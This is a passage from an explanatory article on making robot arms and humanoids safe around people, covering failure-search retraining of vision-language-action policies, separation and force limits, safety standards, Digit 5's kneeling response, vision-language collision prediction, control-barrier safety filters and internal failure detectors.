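Of the other two models in the study, OpenVLA-OFT improved by at least 20 percentage points on all three sets of difficult scenes. π0-FAST gained about 20 points on the random scenes but less than 2 on either of the searched sets, and its success rate on the standard tasks fell from 96.8% to 89.6%. In a test with a real arm, the policy trained with Q-DEG moved to the correct bowl more consistently than the others.

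None of these tests involved people, and two features of the method would need to change before any did. If a policy hits a reaching hand on every attempt, it produces no successful run to imitate, so the search would give that scene a score of zero and skip it, although it is the most dangerous one. The method also keeps the shortest successful run, which is a poor rule around people. An arm that backs off, waits and then finishes takes longer than one that squeezes past somebody's fingers, so the method would copy the more dangerous run. A safer version would discard any run that came too close to a person and ask an operator for a demonstration wherever the policy never succeeded.

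### Why retesting needs fresh scenes

A policy trained on its failures may memorise them. Holding back some scenes from training, as Zhao and colleagues did, guards against this, but scenes from the same search still resemble one another. Training with Q-DEG raised π0.5's success by 44 points on held-out Q-DEG scenes but by only 3 points on scenes from the failure-only search, so a team that had retested only on Q-DEG scenes would have thought the problem mostly solved.

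Chance can also make a policy appear to improve. The random scenes in the table were ones where the original policy had failed at least once in four attempts, so its success rate on them during the search was at most 75%. When Zhao and colleagues ran the same policy on those scenes again, it succeeded 77.4% of the time, because some of the scenes had been included through bad luck. Comparing a new policy's results with the original list of failures would therefore exaggerate the gain, so both policies need new trials.

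Training can also move the weak spots. All the test scenes came from searches against the original policy, so the 81.8% doesn't measure how the new policy would do if the search were repeated against it. Majumdar and colleagues suggest several rounds of searching as future work, each exploring changes similar to those that caused problems before.

For the dining-room robot, the search could start from the empty cells of the audit table, such as the one for a wheelchair user who reaches in. The red team would vary the height, angle and speed of a mannequin's arm until the robot touched it. After operators had recorded demonstrations of suitable retreats, the team would retest the robot with a new search and a sample of ordinary meals. The RoboShackles clips could serve as an additional test set, but they test only whether a policy keeps still.

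### What the newer Gemini Robotics reports disclose

Google DeepMind has continued to red-team its robot models. Its *Gemini Robotics On Device Model Card*, from June 2025, already mentions automated red teaming as a basis for its safety work. *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), the card for the model released that July, reports that safety tests and red teaming on specific robots tracked collision rates, quality of motion and performance in unfamiliar conditions. The card gives success rates on two robots to a tenth of a percentage point, but it doesn't give collision rates or describe any retraining on the failures.

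The announcements for the same generation give more detail about the reasoning model that supervises the VLA. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, introduces ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark that measures, among other things, whether the supervising model refuses unsafe actions and asks for human help when it is unsure. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that this model halted a humanoid when a person was nearby and let it resume once the area was clear. These results for the supervisor don't show whether the VLA itself would still reach for a red block beside somebody's hand.

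*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents the November 2026 model as an advance in safety as well as dexterity. A collision rate would be more useful to a care home choosing a robot, provided the testers also explained how they chose their scenes. A 5% rate would be alarming in ordinary meals but could be good in the hardest scenes found by a long search.

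## Safeguards outside the learned policy

A care home might not need to know a policy's collision rate if a separate safeguard reliably stopped a robot arm before it reached anyone. Factories have long protected workers with fences, laser scanners and controllers that cut a robot's speed or power. These devices work the same way whatever the policy has learned, which is the strongest reason not to rely on demonstration data to keep people safe.

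The case for safeguards outside the learned policy is partly that their reliability is easier to demonstrate. In Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026), Daniele Pucci contrasts a machine that is "clever on average" with one that is "safe in the worst case". More demonstrations can raise the average, but nobody can record every worst case. Industrial safety controllers commonly have to reach *performance level d*, which allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. Engineers can calculate a controller's rate from the failure rates of its few simple parts. For a learned policy they would have to rely on testing, and by the rule of three they would need three million hours without a dangerous failure to show the same rate. Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid robot Digit, has logged just over 65,000 hours, according to Claims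 Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026).

A laser scanner does not need to be trained on examples of the people it protects. It measures the distance to whatever reflects its beam, so a toddler, a wheelchair user and a trolley would all stop the robot arm.

### How far away is far enough?

*Speed and separation monitoring* slows or stops a robot when someone comes closer than a set distance. That distance has to cover everything that happens between the moment a person comes too close and the moment the arm stands still. For an arm that brakes steadily, a simple version is

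$$S=v_h(t_r+t_b)+v_r t_r+\tfrac{1}{2}v_r t_b+m$$

Here $v_h$ is the person's speed towards the robot, $v_r$ is the arm's speed towards the person, $t_r$ is the time the sensor and controller take to react, and $t_b$ is the braking time. The margin $m$ allows for measurement errors and an outstretched hand.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person walks towards the dining-room robot at 1.6 metres a second. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, the arm needs 0.3 seconds to brake from one metre a second, and the margin is 20 centimetres. In the second column, the arm moves at a quarter of that speed and brakes in a quarter of the time. In the third, the arm moves at its original speed, but the sensor system takes 0.5 seconds to react.

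| Part of the distance | Arm at 1 m/s | Arm at 0.25 m/s | Arm at 1 m/s, slow sensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's approach | 64 cm | 28 cm | 128 cm |
| Arm's travel before braking | 10 cm | 2.5 cm | 50 cm |
| Arm's travel while braking | 15 cm | 0.9 cm | 15 cm |
| Margin | 20 cm | 20 cm | 20 cm |
| Total | 109 cm | 51 cm | 213 cm |

The calculation uses no information about the task or the training data. But the residents sit at the table with their hands a few centimetres from the cups. Even the slow arm would have to stay half a metre away, so it couldn't clear a cup until its owner had left.

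The usual alternative is *power and force limiting*, which permits contact but keeps it gentle, mainly by limiting speed and how hard the motors can push. A 5-kilogram mass moving at one metre a second has 2.5 joules of kinetic energy, and a sixteenth of that at a quarter of the speed. The limits apply whether the policy was about to retreat or push on. They don't help much if the arm is holding a knife or a cup of hot tea.

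### Standards for arms and for humanoids

These safeguards are well established for industrial arms. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026) lists speed limits, force limits, separation monitoring, protective stops and emergency stops among the requirements of ISO 10218 and ISO/TS 15066, which cover industrial and collaborative robots. ISO revised ISO 10218 in 2025 and added the requirements for collaborative work to it.

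Humanoids fit these documents less well because a two-legged robot has to keep moving its joints to stay upright. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, which the company wrote before launching its latest robot in September 2026, describes two documents then in preparation. ISO 25785-1, a standard, and ANSI/A3 TR R15.108, a technical report, will cover the safety of industrial mobile robots that balance actively. A third document, ISO/IEC TS 22440, concerns the use of AI in safety functions. Agility is helping to write all three, so it has a stake in what they require.

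The two documents on balancing robots cover industrial machines. Standards have traditionally treated robots for homes and personal assistance as a separate class, and Agility says humanoids blur this distinction. A humanoid that clears tables in a care home could therefore not fit clearly into either class. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and also found that standards lag behind the technology.

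*Physical AI commercialization's safety gap* (Hsu, 2026) criticizes existing safety frameworks more broadly for assuming deterministic machines in controlled settings. The objection about determinism has less force against separation monitoring, because the calculation above depends on how fast the arm can move and how quickly it can brake, not on predicting what the policy will do. The assumption of a controlled setting is harder to give up, because a factory can train its workers and mark its floors, but a family can't rely on a two-year-old to stay away from a robot in the kitchen.

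### Tasks that require contact

eWeek's *Nvidia’s New ‘Halos’ System Aims to Make Robots Safer Around Humans* points out that humanoids can't avoid all contact, because their work includes handing things to people. A rule that always kept the gripper half a metre from any hand would make these handovers impossible.

Developers could relax the rule for handovers and let the gripper approach a hand slowly, with a low limit on force. The system would then have to distinguish a recipient's hand from the hand of someone reaching for the salt. If the learned policy makes that distinction, the safeguard again depends on the training data. A safer design would apply the low speed and force limits to every hand, so that a mistake would cause only a gentle bump.

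Lifting is harder to safeguard. Supporting a 60-kilogram person takes about 590 newtons, and a force limit low enough to make an accidental knock harmless would probably prevent the robot from lifting them. A stop halfway through would leave the person hanging in the robot's arms. Dressing needs little force, but a person may get stuck if the robot stops with their arm half inside a sleeve. For tasks like these, the safe response might be to lower the person or let go of the cloth, and choosing between such responses takes knowledge of the task. A fixed limit can't provide that knowledge, and it couldn't have taught the HABIT policies to pull back either.

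### Digit 5 and the danger of stopping

A robot arm bolted to a table usually becomes safer when it stops, but a humanoid that loses power falls over. Early versions of Agility Robotics' humanoid, Digit, had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit would fall when it lost communication with the controller.

Agility put a dedicated safety computer inside its humanoid robot Digit, which can step in if the main control system has a fault or makes a bad decision. It also added a *category 1 stop*, which, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, keeps the motors powered until the robot can stop gently without falling. The company still considered these measures insufficient and kept every deployed Digit behind physical barriers.

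Digit 5, which Agility unveiled in September 2026, is meant to work near people. It uses AI and new sensors to recognise them, then stops or sits down if necessary, and it signals with lights and sounds before it moves. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes it dropping to its knees when a person comes round a corner. *Agility Launches Digit 5* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that an independent safety controller backs up the AI, and that early customers will get the robot in mid-2027.

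Kneeling makes mechanical sense because it leaves the robot much less far to fall. Digit 5 weighs 284 pounds (129 kilograms) and stands nearly six feet tall. If its centre of mass dropped by one metre in a fall (an assumed figure), it would release about 1,260 joules, some 500 times the energy of the 5-kilogram arm moving at one metre a second. The kneeling response also doesn't depend on whether any demonstration showed a robot giving way to a person.

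If kneeling took 1.5 seconds (another invented figure), someone walking at 1.6 metres a second would cover 2.4 metres before the robot was down. A person who came round a blind corner closer than that would reach the robot while it was still moving. Cameras mounted in the building could provide an earlier warning, and eWeek reports that NVIDIA's safety system lets robots use them. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a similar partnership between Agility and FORT Robotics, which also gives a supervisor a hand-held stop button.

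Kneeling could itself cause harm if Digit were holding a bin above someone. The robot can lift 50 pounds and reach more than seven feet high, and the published accounts of the launch don't explain what it does with a raised load when a person appears.

Agility calls its aim *cooperative safety*, in which the robot shares a space with people but keeps a safe distance. In Tech Briefs, Melonie Wise, then at Agility, distinguished this from collaborative safety, in which a person and a robot can touch the same object at the same time. So even if Digit 5 works as intended, that wouldn't make it safe for the robot to hand someone a cup.

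### Safeguards that have to recognise people

A laser scanner can stop a machine for any object, but a humanoid that knelt whenever it came near an object would get little done. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, an Agility interviewee says the robot must first recognise a human, "not a stone pillar", and then power off parts of itself. Agility is building this detection system on a computer and software from NVIDIA.

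A learned detector brings back the problem the safeguard was supposed to avoid, because it also depends on training data. The detectors that missed more children and more people with hidden legs are examples of what can go wrong. An independent safety controller can stop the robot very reliably once it receives a signal, but it can't respond to a person the detector has missed. Performance level d would therefore offer little reassurance if it applied only to the wiring behind the detector.

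For now, Agility protects against this mainly by choosing where its robots work. The company started in factories and warehouses because it could make and check assumptions about who would be there. This narrowed the deployment distribution instead of broadening the training data. Agility also plans to measure how often its AI fails and to watch for unexpected conditions after deployment. Its account gives no miss rates for factory workers or anyone else.

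### Can vision-language models foresee a collision?

Large vision-language models have learned from far more varied images than most person detectors, so they might be better monitors. In May 2026, Wang and colleagues tested whether three such models could tell when a robot had hit something or was about to. They simulated 2,940 episodes in which a robot moved around indoor rooms with a person, and labeled them using the simulator's contact record.

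Each test clip had images from three moments. In one task, the model had to say whether the robot was safe, touching the surroundings or touching the person. In the other, it had to predict whether either kind of collision was about to happen. Each task had 450 clips, split equally among the three answers. Some of the safe clips were near misses, in which the robot came within 1.5 metres of the person without touching them.

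The table shows results for ordinary colour images, with all camera views available. The first two columns give the *macro-F1* score, which averages performance over the three answers and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The last column gives the share of near misses that the model wrongly predicted to be collisions.

| Who judged the clips | Current contact | Imminent collision | False alarms on near misses |
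|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.2 | 47.5 | 74.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.2 | 48.9 | 70.0% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 46.3 | 40.8 | 34.0% |
| One human expert | 74.1 | 75.3 | 22.2% |

The best early-warning score was 51.2, from Gemini 3.1 Pro with coloured depth images. Accuracy on clips of an imminent collision with a person averaged 57% across the models and image types. Gemini Robotics-ER, which Google trained for robotics, raised fewer false alarms but wasn't better overall at recognising collisions.

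An overhead map of the room cut false alarms to between 6% and 34%, but it also made the models worse at recognising current contact, since a map doesn't show whether a gripper is touching a sleeve. A monitor would probably need both kinds of view.

The models did worst at predicting collisions with furniture or walls. In about half of these errors, they attributed the collision to the person instead, apparently because a person stands out more than a door frame. These collisions can also hurt people, for example when a robot hits a table and tips a hot drink into someone's lap.

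Wang and colleagues then tested GPT-5.5 on real recordings of a mobile robot among walking people. Nobody collided with the robot, so the model only had to tell safe distances from near-collisions. It was right 52% of the time about the current state, about as good as guessing, and 66% of the time about the near future. Its distance estimates had little relation to the measured distances. Each result comes from only 50 clips, filmed by a camera on a person's head, but the problem evidently isn't limited to simulated images.

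OpenAI and Google have released stronger models since, so these scores don't show what the best current model could do. But better recognition wouldn't solve the timing problem. The clips of human collisions ended between 0.17 and 0.67 seconds before contact, and the fast arm in the earlier example takes 0.4 seconds to react and stop. A model that needed a full second to answer would be too late in every clip. Simple distance sensors are better suited to triggering the stop, and a vision-language model could handle slower judgements, such as whether the cup is hot.

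### A filter that steers around obstacles

A robot that stops for every obstacle may never finish its work. A *safety filter* can instead adjust the policy's movement so that the arm goes around the obstacle. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studied how these adjustments affect the policy.

Their filter uses a *control barrier function*, $h(x)$, which measures how far the robot in state $x$ is from a collision. At each step the filter solves

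$$a_{\text{safe}}=\arg\min_{\tilde a}\ \tfrac12\lVert\tilde a-a\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(x,\tilde a)+\alpha(h(x))\ge 0$$

The filter chooses the action closest to the policy's proposal $a$ that doesn't let the gap shrink too fast. The function $\alpha$ sets the permitted rate. Suppose that rate, per second, is twice the current gap. When the gap is 10 centimetres, the gripper may approach at up to 20 centimetres a second. If the policy then proposes to move forward at 30 and sideways at 10, the filter cuts the forward speed to 20 and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. When the gap is one centimetre, the limit on the forward speed drops to 2 centimetres a second.

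A safety filter can prevent a collision but still ruin the task. If it pushes the gripper off the route that operators demonstrated, it can set off the compounding errors that Ross and colleagues analysed.

Huang and colleagues tried to solve this with more varied demonstrations. They used a robot arm for two tasks, putting a sponge in a basket and closing a drawer, and placed an obstacle on the direct route in every test. They fine-tuned π0.5 and GR00T N1.5 on 50 ordinary demonstrations of each task plus 150 more of one of three kinds:

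- *Ordinary* demonstrations took the direct route. Obstacles stood nearby but never in the way.
- *Diverse* demonstrations took curved routes or routes shifted to the left or right, again with nothing in the way.
- *Avoidance* demonstrations went over, left or right of an obstacle that blocked the route.

The table shows how often the robot finished the task without a collision, in 20 trials per figure.

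| Training data and safeguard | Sponge, π0.5 | Sponge, GR00T | Drawer, π0.5 | Drawer, GR00T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no filter | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary, with filter | 5% | 40% | 5% | 40% |
| Diverse, with filter | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Avoidance, with filter | 75% | 75% | 90% | 90% |

Without the filter, the policies hit the obstacle in every trial, though they often still finished the task. The filter prevented every collision, but π0.5 then almost never finished. Its completion rate on the drawer-closing task, counting runs with collisions, fell from 45% to 5%. The filter interfered less with GR00T, which even finished the sponge task slightly more often with the filter than without it.

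The diverse demonstrations restored most of the lost performance, although none of them showed a blocked route. Over all four columns, they led to 57 safe successes in 80 trials, compared with 66 for the avoidance demonstrations, a difference that could be due to chance. This is encouraging because developers can record varied routes without knowing which obstacles the robot will meet.

Every policy was trained on 200 demonstrations, so the number of demonstrations doesn't explain the gain. With 50 extra demonstrations instead of 150, π0.5 still put the sponge away safely in 50% of trials after diverse training and 60% after avoidance training. The benefit also carried over between tasks. When π0.5 was trained on 100 avoidance demonstrations with the sponge and 100 ordinary ones with the drawer, it closed the drawer safely in 65% of trials, compared with 5% when all the demonstrations were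 ordinary.

Huang and colleagues also moved the obstacles, enlarged them and replaced them with unfamiliar ones. In each case, training on either kind of varied data beat training on ordinary data by at least 20 percentage points. With two obstacles at once, or a flexible gooseneck object in the way, π0.5 succeeded in at least 55% of trials after training on varied data and at most 5% after training on ordinary data.

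A short proof supports the approach. Let $d_0$ be the distance between the states in the ordinary demonstrations and the states that the filtered robot visits, and let $d_\nu$ be the same distance for the new demonstrations. If the new ones make up a share $\beta$ of the data, the distance for the combined dataset is at most

$$(1-\beta)\,d_0+\beta\,d_\nu$$

Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 2, $d_0$ is 1.6 and $d_\nu$ is 1.0. With 150 new demonstrations out of 200, the combined distance is at most 1.15. The experiments are better evidence than the proof, because the proof treats the states that the filtered robot visits as fixed, although a retrained policy would visit different ones, and because smaller distances don't guarantee success.

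With the filter off, π0.5 avoided collisions in the sponge task in 80% of trials after diverse training and 65% after avoidance training. With unfamiliar obstacles, these rates fell to 50% and 35%. Varied data is a large improvement on colliding every time, but it is nowhere near reliable enough to replace the filter around people.

The filter has limits too. The 240 filtered trials behind the table had no collisions, but by the rule of three, the collision rate could still be as high as about 1.3%. The obstacles were tabletop objects, which the filter found with an image detector and a depth camera, so it wouldn't protect a hand that the detector missed. It modelled the gripper as an ellipsoid but not the rest of the arm, so it couldn't stop the robot's elbow from hitting someone. Its formula also accounts only for the robot's own movement, but a hand moving towards the gripper would close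 the gap even if the arm were still. A filter for use around people would need to track the hand's speed as well, and sometimes make the arm retreat.

### Signs of failure inside the policy

After the filter pushes a policy off course, the robot may keep moving without making progress. *SAFE* (2025) describes a detector that checks the VLA's internal activity for signs of this, so that the robot can stop or ask for help.

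Researchers ran VLAs on many tasks and labelled each run as a success or a failure. Failed runs tended to produce similar internal activity, even when the tasks differed. The researchers then trained a small network to compute a failure score at each step from the activity in the VLA's final layer. The network adds less than a millisecond of computing time.

The alarm sounds when the score crosses a threshold set by *conformal prediction*. This method uses the peak scores from successful runs to choose a threshold that at most a share $\alpha$ of new successful runs should cross. With $\alpha$ at 5%, a robot that completed a hundred tasks a day should stop needlessly at most five times a day on average. The guarantee assumes that new runs resemble the ones used to set the threshold, which is doubtful for an unfamiliar task. It also doesn't limit how many failures the alarm misses.

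The main test measured how often a randomly chosen failed run received a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, where guessing would give 50%. The table shows averages over four combinations of VLA and simulated benchmark.

| Detector | Familiar tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| *SAFE*, simplest version | 81.4% | 78.0% |
| *SAFE*, version with a memory of earlier steps | 82.3% | 77.0% |
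| Best alternative on unseen tasks | 81.3% | 73.9% |

The small drop on unseen tasks is the most useful result, because nobody can collect failures for every job a general-purpose robot might do. Other methods did better in two of the four combinations, but they had to sample several actions at each step, which slows a VLA down. *SAFE* also tested a real arm on 13 tasks, with 30 successes and 30 failures for each, and the simplest version of its method again performed best.

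With a score of 78%, the detector still misranks more than one pair in five, so it is better suited to calling an operator than to being the only protection for someone's fingers. It also learned from task-success labels, which don't record near misses. Developers could label near misses as failures and retrain it, but they would first need recordings of them.
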